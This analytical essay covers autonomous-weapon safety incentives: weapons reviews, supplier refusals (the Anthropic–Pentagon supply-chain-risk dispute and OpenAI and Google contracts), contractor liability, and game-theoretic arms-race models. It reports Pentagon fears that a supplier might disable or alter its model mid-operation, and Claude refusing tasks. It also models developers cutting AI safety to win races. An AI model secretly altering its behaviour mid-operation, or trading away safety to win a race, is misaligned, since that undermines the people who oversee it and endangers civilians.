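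Reviewers also respond to what their superiors record. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September, Hegseth told officials who approve counter-drone weapons to treat delays as operational risks. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected copy, dated November 5, tells officials to log any delay or denial of their requests as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The corrections mainly changed which lawyer passes on completed legal reviews, and lawyers still have to review the weapons.

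There is a reasonable case for this, because unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases, slow paperwork has delayed defences against them, and the targets are machines. A spokesman for the task force said the aim was to remove barriers to "lawful, safe, and effective" operations. The same rule would be much more dangerous if it were applied to drones that hunt people.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a hunting drone has a fault causing one wrongful strike per 1,000 sorties. As in the earlier example, the army traces 6% of wrongful strikes to the design. If the reviewer approves the drone, the chance that anyone traces such a strike to its design over its first 1,000 sorties is about 1.2%. If the reviewer rejects it, the denial is certain to appear in the log. An official who wants to avoid trouble in their career will therefore approve the drone.

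The pressure for speed will probably grow. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon wants the new command, which will bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, to begin operating by October 2027. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that oversees its operational testing, while the Senate committee's draft would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against a capable enemy. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would give reviewers evidence to cite when they reject a weapon.

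## Competition between arms and AI suppliers

Legal reviewers can judge only the weapons that suppliers offer them. A supplier can keep a design out of the competition before that review by refusing to build it or to sell the software it needs. But weapons suppliers have a much weaker commercial reason to avoid dangerous products than suppliers in most markets, where customers who get hurt stop buying.

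### Customers who don't get hurt

Drone makers sell to governments, and a government may be satisfied with a drone that wrongly kills people. Those people, unlike airline passengers, are not the maker's customers. Many makers also depend on one large customer, and if it pays for hits, they can't easily find another that pays for restraint.

Secrecy keeps information from suppliers as well as the public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks its model, Claude, or change a model once the Pentagon has it. Google can't see how the Pentagon uses its models on isolated classified networks either, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. If one of these models helped put a hospital on a target list, its maker would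 probably find out only through news reports, if it found out at all.

### The government contractor defence

Lawsuits could make up for some of this, but American law often protects military suppliers from them. The main case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, as the military's contract required. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

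1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning is that nobody can sue the government for choosing a design, so nobody should be able to get around that by suing the manufacturer. *Covering the Contractors* (2017), from the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, explains that suppliers would also raise their prices to insure themselves against such suits, so the government would pay anyway.

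The government contractor defence would probably protect a drone maker from liability if the Pentagon approved a drone that attacks when it is 60% sure of its target, and the maker built exactly that and warned officials that it would sometimes hit civilians. The duty to warn gives makers a reason to disclose faults. But it covers only dangers they know about, so a maker that never tests whether its drone mistakes farmers for fighters has less to disclose.

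The U.S. Supreme Court restated the limits of this defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). It generally doesn't cover stock models, or defects in features the government didn't specify. If the Pentagon specifies a drone's range and warhead but not how its software should tell soldiers from farmers, the maker could still be liable when the software mistakes farmers for soldiers.

*Hencely* concerned a Taliban operative who worked for a contractor, Fluor, and bombed an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The Army mainly blamed Fluor's poor supervision. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the wartime setting did not by itself block a wounded soldier's lawsuit, because the military had not authorised the conduct he sued over. The dissenters thought such suits would make courts examine combat decisions. Congress could side with the dissenters by passing a law that widens contractors' protection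 from these suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

An American pilot's father and an American soldier brought these cases. The family of a farmer killed abroad would have to find a court willing to hear them, then use records held by the army to prove that software caused the death. A contractor can still escape liability if its conduct amounts to the military's own decision, and launching an attack looks very much like such a decision. Liability therefore gives makers more reason to protect the soldiers who use a drone than the civilians below it.

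### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

Customers and courts put so little pressure on suppliers that the limits suppliers set themselves matter more. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest recent test of what happens to a supplier that insists on such limits.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked for Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

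In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepted that weapons which select and attack targets with no human in the loop may prove critical to national defence, but he thought today's leading AI models were not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

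The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Voters can't remove a software executive as they can a president. Also, if ten suppliers each set their own limits, officers would need to know ten sets of terms before an operation. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception, but a commander would understandably not want to phone a company during an attack.

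This argument works well against a supplier that sells a tool and then interferes with how the army uses it, but less well against one that announces beforehand which uses it won't sell the tool for, since the government can then buy from someone else. Amodei conceded that military decisions belong to the department and that it may choose its contractors.

"Lawful" is also a looser limit than it sounds, because American policy on autonomous weapons doesn't ban any type of weapon and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy itself. A supplier that accepts any lawful use therefore largely lets its customer set the limit. Defenders of the Pentagon can fairly answer that Congress should tighten the law if it is too loose, and that Anthropic has no special authority to fill the gap, but a company doesn't need authority over the army to decline a sale.

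### The "supply chain risk" designation

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

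Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation.

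Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 27 | September 25 |
| Who counts as a risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
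| Was the designation retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California court found that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also noted that on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The email seems inconsistent with suspecting its recipient of sabotage.

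The appeals court didn't think Anthropic was a saboteur either. The majority saw no reason to doubt its "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal during a battle. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's earlier refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The California court had attributed what appears to be the same incident to a problem with the commercial version, and said Anthropic promptly helped to fix it.

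According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the majority's reading would let the government apply the label to any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. Her warning matters beyond AI, because a drone maker that programs its drones to break off attacks near civilians is also restricting what its product will do.

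Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until it rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, though other agencies can use it. On November 20, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

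### What the other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons among the uses it rules out. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the contract would still allow considerable autonomy.

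OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. The Pentagon can reach it only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee its use. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre, so this arrangement rules out using the model in the hunting drones that jamming encourages. It is less clear that it rules out using the model to assign targets to a group of drones before launch or over a working link. OpenAI says it is confident that its safeguards prevent any such use.

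An amendment on March 2 added an explicit ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood when it signed. Howard and Versweyveld argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that the published wording doesn't do this. If they are right, Trump's order in June to update the policy on autonomous weapons could change what OpenAI has agreed to.

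By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). All eight accepted "any lawful use" of their AI. When Senator Warren, a Democrat, wrote to seven companies in July, neither they nor the Pentagon had published the full contracts (Warren, 2026).

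| Company | Limit on autonomous weapons | Means of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare | The contract only |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of them where law or policy requires human control | Cloud-only access, its own safety software and cleared staff |
| Google | The model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | No right to veto lawful operations |

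### The replacement argument

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is a version of an argument that engineers and executives often use to justify military work:

1. If a careful supplier refuses a contract, the army will give it to another supplier.
2. The other supplier will be less careful.
3. So a refusal doesn't prevent the weapon, and makes it worse.
4. So careful suppliers should take the contract.

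Events in 2026 supported the first premise. The Pentagon had one replacement within hours and eight suppliers within nine weeks. The second premise is harder to judge. Anthropic's limit had firmer wording than OpenAI's, but OpenAI has more ways to notice misuse. No public evidence shows that any of the replacement models is choosing targets for an autonomous weapon.

How much worse the rival is makes a large difference. Suppose a careful firm's targeting software would make 10 wrongful strikes per 1,000 sorties and its rival's would make 50. If the careful firm refuses and nobody replaces it, the army does without the drones and these strikes don't happen. Refusing then reduces the expected number of wrongful strikes only if the chance of replacement is below 20%. If the rival's software would make 12, refusing is better as long as that chance is below about 83%. (This ignores whatever the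 army would use instead, such as artillery, which might be worse than either.)

A refusal can therefore do some good when few firms could take over the work. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the threat to compel Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon did not think the company would be easy to replace. Only a handful of companies make models of that quality. Many more can make small attack drones, whose recognition software can run on modules that cost a few hundred dollars. The qualifying event for the Pentagon's second Gauntlet had 79 systems entered. If one of their makers had refused to let its drone choose targets, the refusal would have made little difference to the supply.

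Switching suppliers also takes time. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and used it in the war against Iran after the talks had collapsed. Suppose an army flies 1,000 sorties a month for two years. With the careful firm's software, it makes 10 wrongful strikes per 1,000 sorties, or 240 in total. If a refusal leaves it without the software for six months and it then makes 12 per 1,000 with the rival's, the total falls to 216. If it makes 50 per 1,000 with the rival's, the total rises to 900. Anthropic gave up some of the leverage this delay provides by promising a smooth transition, presumably because it did not want to disrupt operations already under way.

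A supplier's refusal is strongest when its rivals adopt the same limit. OpenAI and Google both say they oppose autonomous weapons without human oversight. If they and the other suppliers had all rejected the "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon would have had to accept a limit, force a company to supply it or build its own model. But the first supplier to sign would get the work. OpenAI said it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Offering those terms to everyone might have protected Anthropic, but it would also have made OpenAI's looser wording the standard.

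By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon may have taught other suppliers not to refuse. In the Price equation, the exclusion is selection against a supplier with a firm limit. If a rival drops its own limit to avoid the same treatment, the average changes through transmission. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It could survive this because most of its customers are civilians, and Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports a surge in public use of Claude. A drone maker that sells only to armies would have no civilian customers to fall back on.

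### Google and Project Maven

Employees can also get a supplier to refuse military work, at least for a while. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and adopted principles that ruled out work on weapons and surveillance.

Palantir took over the work on Maven. The programme grew from a contract worth a few million dollars to $13 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, and later helped prepare the American target list in Iran. This is the best historical evidence for the first premise of the replacement argument. It doesn't establish the second premise, because nobody knows whether Google's version would have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

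In February 2025 Google removed the passage in its AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance, citing global competition for leadership in AI. In April 2026 more than 600 employees urged the company to refuse classified military work. Google signed a contract for such work anyway, and the contract reportedly lets the government request changes to the model's safety settings. Legal experts say the contract's safety clauses are unenforceable, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

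But Google had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms in February. It officially cited a lack of resources, but according to records seen by Bloomberg, the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google was apparently willing to sell the Pentagon a general-purpose model but not to build the swarm software. Staff objections may work best against such narrow projects, which depend on particular engineers. Once a general model exists, the customer can adapt it without asking the engineers who built it.

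### Exports and the "combat-proven" label

Foreign buyers could in principle reward restraint that a maker's own government ignores, but most of what they learn about a drone comes from its war record. Makers advertise this record with the label "combat-proven", which means that an army has used the drone in a real war with results good enough to publicize. The label is useful because a drone that got through Russian jamming will probably get through other jamming, but buyers can't learn from it whom the drone hit.

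Suppose the careless drone in the earlier example has flown 1,000 sorties. Its maker can advertise 660 hits, compared with 600 for the careful drone. The careless drone also made 50 wrongful strikes, and the army traced three of them to its design. A buyer who asks about civilians will hear of those three at most, and of none if the army keeps them secret.

There is little public evidence on how often buyers ask how an autonomous weapon chooses its targets. States that have joined Additional Protocol I should ask, because their duty to review new weapons also covers imports. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted drone, became famous for destroying Armenian armour in 2020, and more than 30 countries have bought it. In January 2022 an Ethiopian drone strike killed more than 50 displaced people sheltering at a school in Tigray, and Human Rights Watch linked the bomb fragments to a type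 that the TB2 carries. The TB2 continued to sell after the strike, and buyers could reasonably blame the Ethiopian military because people had chosen the target. Buyers would have less reason to excuse a drone that had chosen the school itself, if they could find out that it had done so.

Export controls mostly concern the buyer's behaviour rather than the weapon's. The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to refuse a sale if there is an overriding risk that the buyer will use the arms for serious violations of the laws of war. A drone that selects targets poorly could pass this check if the buyer has a good record. The treaty's list of weapons doesn't mention software, and the United States, Russia, Turkey and Israel are not parties. A government could add a condition about target selection to its own export licences. American courts have extended the contractor defence to some exports.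 In *Miller v. United Technologies Corp*, the defence covered suppliers of an F-16B fighter that the United States had bought for resale to Egypt.

Investors could refuse to fund makers of careless weapons, as some funds already do with makers of cluster munitions, but they would need to know which weapons are careless. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, so refusing an army doesn't have to scare investors away. Its investors were probably attracted by its civilian business, though, and a firm that makes only drones would find it harder to raise money after losing the army's orders.

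Insurers have a stronger reason to find out if courts let victims sue. Suppose each of the three traced strikes costs the careless drone's maker $1 million in damages. Spread over 1,000 one-way drones, the damages add $3,000, plus the insurer's own costs, to each drone that the Pentagon buys for $4,500. The Supreme Court in *Boyle* saw such price increases as a reason to protect suppliers, because the government would end up paying. But the increases would help the farmer, because the army would have to pay more for the drone that is more likely to kill him.

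## Arms races and pressure to cut safeguards

An army that pays extra for a careful drone may find itself fighting an army that doesn't. Many people expect this fear to keep dangerous autonomous weapons in service even in states that dislike them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A rival may field a weapon that is faster or less restrained.
2. Falling behind that rival would be worse than fielding a flawed weapon.
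3. So each state drops tests and human checks, whatever it expects the other to do.
4. Neither state ends up ahead, and both have more dangerous weapons, although both would have preferred that neither dropped anything.

The former British minister Al Carns relied on the first premise when he argued that Britain must be able to remove humans from targeting. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College publication, relies on the second. It warns that the American military will risk either fielding unvalidated weapons or letting the enemy set the pace if it waits for a war with a major power before reforming.

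### Keeping or cutting safeguards

Suppose two states, North and South, each decide whether to keep their safeguards or cut them. If only one state cuts them, it gains 3 from its faster weapons and its rival loses 5. If both cut them, these effects cancel out. Each state that cuts its safeguards also loses 1, because its weapons will sometimes hit its own troops or start fights it didn't want. North's payoff comes first in each cell.

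| | South keeps | South cuts |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| North cuts | 2, −5 | −1, −1 |

North does better by cutting its safeguards whether South keeps its own (2 instead of 0) or cuts them (−1 instead of −5). The same is true for South, so both cut and get −1, when both could have had 0 by keeping their safeguards. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of how each side making its own best choice can leave everyone worse off.

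The result depends heavily on the cost that a state inflicts on itself by cutting, which was 1 in this example.

| Self-inflicted cost | What each state does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts, and both end up no worse off than if both had kept their safeguards |
| Between 0 and 3 | Cuts, though both would prefer that neither did (prisoner's dilemma) |
| Between 3 and 5 | Keeps if it expects the other to keep, and cuts if it expects the other to cut (stag hunt) |
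| Above 5 | Keeps, whatever the other does |

Mutual restraint is stable once the penalty for cutting safeguards exceeds 3, because neither side then gains by cutting them alone. In a stag hunt, though, a false rumour that South has cut its safeguards could make North cut its own.

People who accept the same game theory can therefore still disagree about which game describes a situation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in such situations, treats a defence minister's decision about autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) looks for similar cost thresholds in a race between two states to build superintelligence, and argues that self-interest could lead them to pause.

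Repeating the choice can also make restraint stable. Suppose each state keeps its safeguards until the other cuts, and then cuts for good. With a self-inflicted loss of 1, cutting first gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later round. The expected losses outweigh the gain if the chance of another round is always above two-thirds. But this only works if each state can see what the other has done. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) points out that autonomy may be little more than a checkbox in the software, so a drone that needs an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

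### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

States can also cut only some of their safeguards. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and let safety vary by degree. They think the model could also apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

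A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The calculation is shortest when no team knows any capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount, x, raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is x × s × e/µ. But each of the n teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut adds x to the risk of ruining that victory, so the expected loss is x/n. The gain and loss are equal when s × e/µ = 1/n, so the equilibrium safety level is s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

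The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, using the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity both raise the risk here. (Extra rivals can lower it when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.)

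Information about capability makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. If all teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to 1, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. Spying on a rival's capability could therefore do harm, but learning that a rival has kept its safeguards could help sustain restraint.

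For drones, much depends on µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. In the model, giving up all safety is worth 1 point, while differences in skill are worth up to µ points. The careless drone in the earlier example gains hits by attacking on weaker evidence, but terminal guidance could add about five times as many per sortie. If µ were 5, even five bitter rivals who knew neither their own capabilities nor each other's would choose complete safety. Two bitter rivals who knew each other's capabilities would still run a 19% risk of disaster.

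### Han's safe and unsafe developers

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team calculates its best choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead have developers copy whoever is doing well, which is closer to selection. Each developer either always works safely, never works safely, or starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move.

Unsafe developers work v times as fast and avoid the cost of safety, but each has a chance p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. Count the prize as 1 per round of work for a safe developer that wins alone. The average payoffs are then roughly these:

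- Two safe developers share the prize and get 1/2 each.
- An unsafe developer beats a safe one and finishes sooner, so it gets v × (1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing.
- Two unsafe developers get v × (1 − p)/2 each.

When p is above 1 − 1/v, the developers are better off if they all work safely, but that isn't enough to make safe work spread. If a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent, safe work earns more only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

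When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, unsafe work spreads at any risk below 78%. Between 33% and 78%, it leaves the developers worse off than if all had worked safely. With five developers in each race, this upper threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. Copying the opponent's last move doesn't change the thresholds, since a short race is decided too soon for retaliation to matter.

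In a long race, the gains from each round and detection both matter more than the final prize. A developer caught working unsafely earns nothing in that round. With the paper's example values, if nobody detects unsafe work, developers who always work safely can keep up with unsafe ones only when the risk of a setback is above 64%. If detection succeeds half the time, they can keep up even with no setbacks.

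Buying drones every few months looks more like the long race, which would be encouraging if somebody could take away a careless state's gains. In a market, a regulator can block the sale of an unsafe product, but if South learns that North's drones attack farmers, it usually can't stop North from using them.

### When foreign civilians bear the harm

In both models, carelessness hurts the racers. Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster, and Han and colleagues make the unsafe developer lose its winnings. (In a variant where the safe opponent also loses out, the short-race thresholds stay the same.) These assumptions are reasonable for an AI that might escape its makers' control, but much less so for a drone that kills farmers behind enemy lines.

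Suppose that in Armstrong's race a "disaster" kills only foreign civilians, and every team's payoff depends only on who wins. Cutting safety still raises a team's chance of winning, but no longer puts its payoff at risk. Every team with any enmity then chooses no safety, however large µ is, so the drone example is no longer reassuring.

Something similar happens in Han's short race. Suppose unsafe work has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, but only one disaster in ten hurts the developer and the rest hurt foreigners. The developer's own risk, p, is then 6%, far below the 33% above which developers would be better off if they all worked safely. Unsafe work spreads whether p is 60% or 6%, but at 6% it no longer leaves the developers worse off than if they had all worked safely.

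Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only for the dilemma in the middle range. A follow-up, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), adds that punishing all unsafe development can lower social welfare. But in the model, social welfare is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the farmers. Counting them could show that a race that seems to need no regulation needs a lot.

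The same problem affects the arms-race argument. If the self-inflicted harm is 0, both states cut their safeguards and neither is worse off. They then have little selfish reason to negotiate a treaty, although people usually describe the race as a trap that both would like to escape. Lost allies and angry voters can make a state bear some of the harm it causes, but often only a little.

### Friendly fire and loss of control

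Some failures hurt the army that uses the weapon. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he argues that militaries will need rules for AI because they want their weapons to work as intended.

Scharre's best example is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Humans were in the loop both times, but they didn't understand what the system was doing, partly because of its automation. After the second incident, the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. By contrast, after the strike on the school in Minab, Centcom expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The comparison isn't exact, since the software's role in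 Minab is much less clear, but armies react fast when a weapon kills their own people.

Fear of friendly fire can also give militaries a reason to keep a person in the decision to attack. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene. *In Defence of Combat Robots*, a Quillette essay in favour of these weapons, concedes that an enemy might hack them in mid-battle and turn them on their owners.

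Whether this helps civilians depends on how an army fixes the problem. Suppose the careless drone hits its own side's troops six times per 1,000 sorties, in addition to its other mistakes. The army detects nearly all of these incidents because it counts its own dead. Over the same 1,000 sorties, the drone gets 60 more hits than its careful rival, so it loses its advantage if the army considers each friendly-fire incident worse than losing 10 hits. But the maker can program the drone not to attack anything on its own side of the front. This stops the friendly fire and restores the careless drone's lead, but leaves the farmers on the other side no safer.

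An army's self-interest protects civilians best when the same fault endangers both civilians and the army's success. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe how recognition software can fail in conditions it wasn't trained for. Software trained in forests, for example, may misidentify vehicles in a desert. An army that fixes this to stop wasting drones will probably also hit fewer civilian trucks.

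When a state loses control of a weapon, the harm can also fall mainly on outsiders. NotPetya, a Russian computer worm released in 2017, spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and did $10 billion of damage around the world. A state that expects others to suffer most of the damage has less reason to build in safeguards.

### Whether an arms race is under way

Scharre doubts that military competition in AI is an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), he uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires at least two rival states to increase military spending abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year instead of the usual 4–5%. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI's share was roughly 1%, and that militaries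 were really competing over who could adopt the technology best.

Good evidence from the United States supports this view. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks, including bureaucracy, cultural inertia and testing requirements. But a small share of a huge budget can still buy many cheap drones. Spending is also a poor measure of whether states are cutting safeguards, since skipping a test saves money.

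Scharre accepts that danger. He describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, and warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety. One of his examples is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem. That problem then caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

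The V-22 case weakens the claim that militaries will keep safeguards because they want reliable weapons. The programme skipped the tests even though the people at risk were American servicemembers. The case also shows that the pressure needn't come from a foreign rival, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

A military that adopts weapons slowly can still rush their testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. An army could likewise spend years arguing over who should own its drones and then allow only three weeks to test them.

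### Faster wars and cheaper wars

Altmann and Sauer are more worried about the race itself. They argue that autonomous weapons will spread easily because software is easy to copy or steal and many parts are civilian products. Crude versions that ignore the law are the easiest to build. In Armstrong's terms, the race would have many teams, including some that take few precautions.

Altmann and Sauer also fear that autonomous weapons could start wars by accident. If two swarms face each other during a crisis, one might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket launch and attack before anyone could check. During the Cold War, people repeatedly caught such false alarms. Altmann and Sauer compare the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when high-speed trading software helped send American share prices plunging. Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading during the crash, but no authority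 can halt a war in the same way.

This danger could turn the game between North and South into what game theorists call chicken. Suppose accidental war lowers each state's payoff by a further 5, to −6, when both cut their safeguards. Each would then rather hold back alone, and get −5, than join a rival that has already cut. But a state that cuts first still gets 2, so the likely result is that one state cuts and the other holds back.

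Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that leaders will find it politically easier to start a war if autonomous weapons let them risk fewer of their own soldiers' lives. Better targeting wouldn't solve this problem. For the sake of argument, they assume that the weapons don't increase civilian casualties compared with conventional war. If the weapons cut civilian deaths per war by 30%, but the number of similar wars rose by 50%, total civilian deaths would rise by 5%.

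It seems plausible that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start, especially when a strong state attacks a weak one, but nobody knows how large the effect would be. Scharre sees arguments in both directions. Overconfidence in AI might encourage attacks, and it is hard to compare two armies' software without fighting. On the other hand, better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder, and drones seem to have made the front in Ukraine more static. If the effect is real, competition between drone designs wouldn't correct it, because tests of hits and wrongful strikes don't measure whether a weapon makes wars easier to start.

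### "If we don't build it, they will"

The prediction that arms races will push states to cut safeguards is already partly true. Russia has probably used drones that select their own targets, and Ukraine has tried them. Scharre notes that the US National Security Commission on AI expected Russia and China to field systems that were less rigorously tested than American ones.

It is hard to know whether a rival would have built a weapon if its opponent had held back. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Gas then made soldiers on both sides suffer more without giving either side much of an advantage. Predicting that a rival will build a weapon can help make it happen, which is one reason Scharre advises governments not to talk about an "AI arms race".

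The prediction also leaves largely open how careful the weapon has to be. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster but worse decisions. The answer depends on how much worse the decisions are, since a careless drone can also be less effective.

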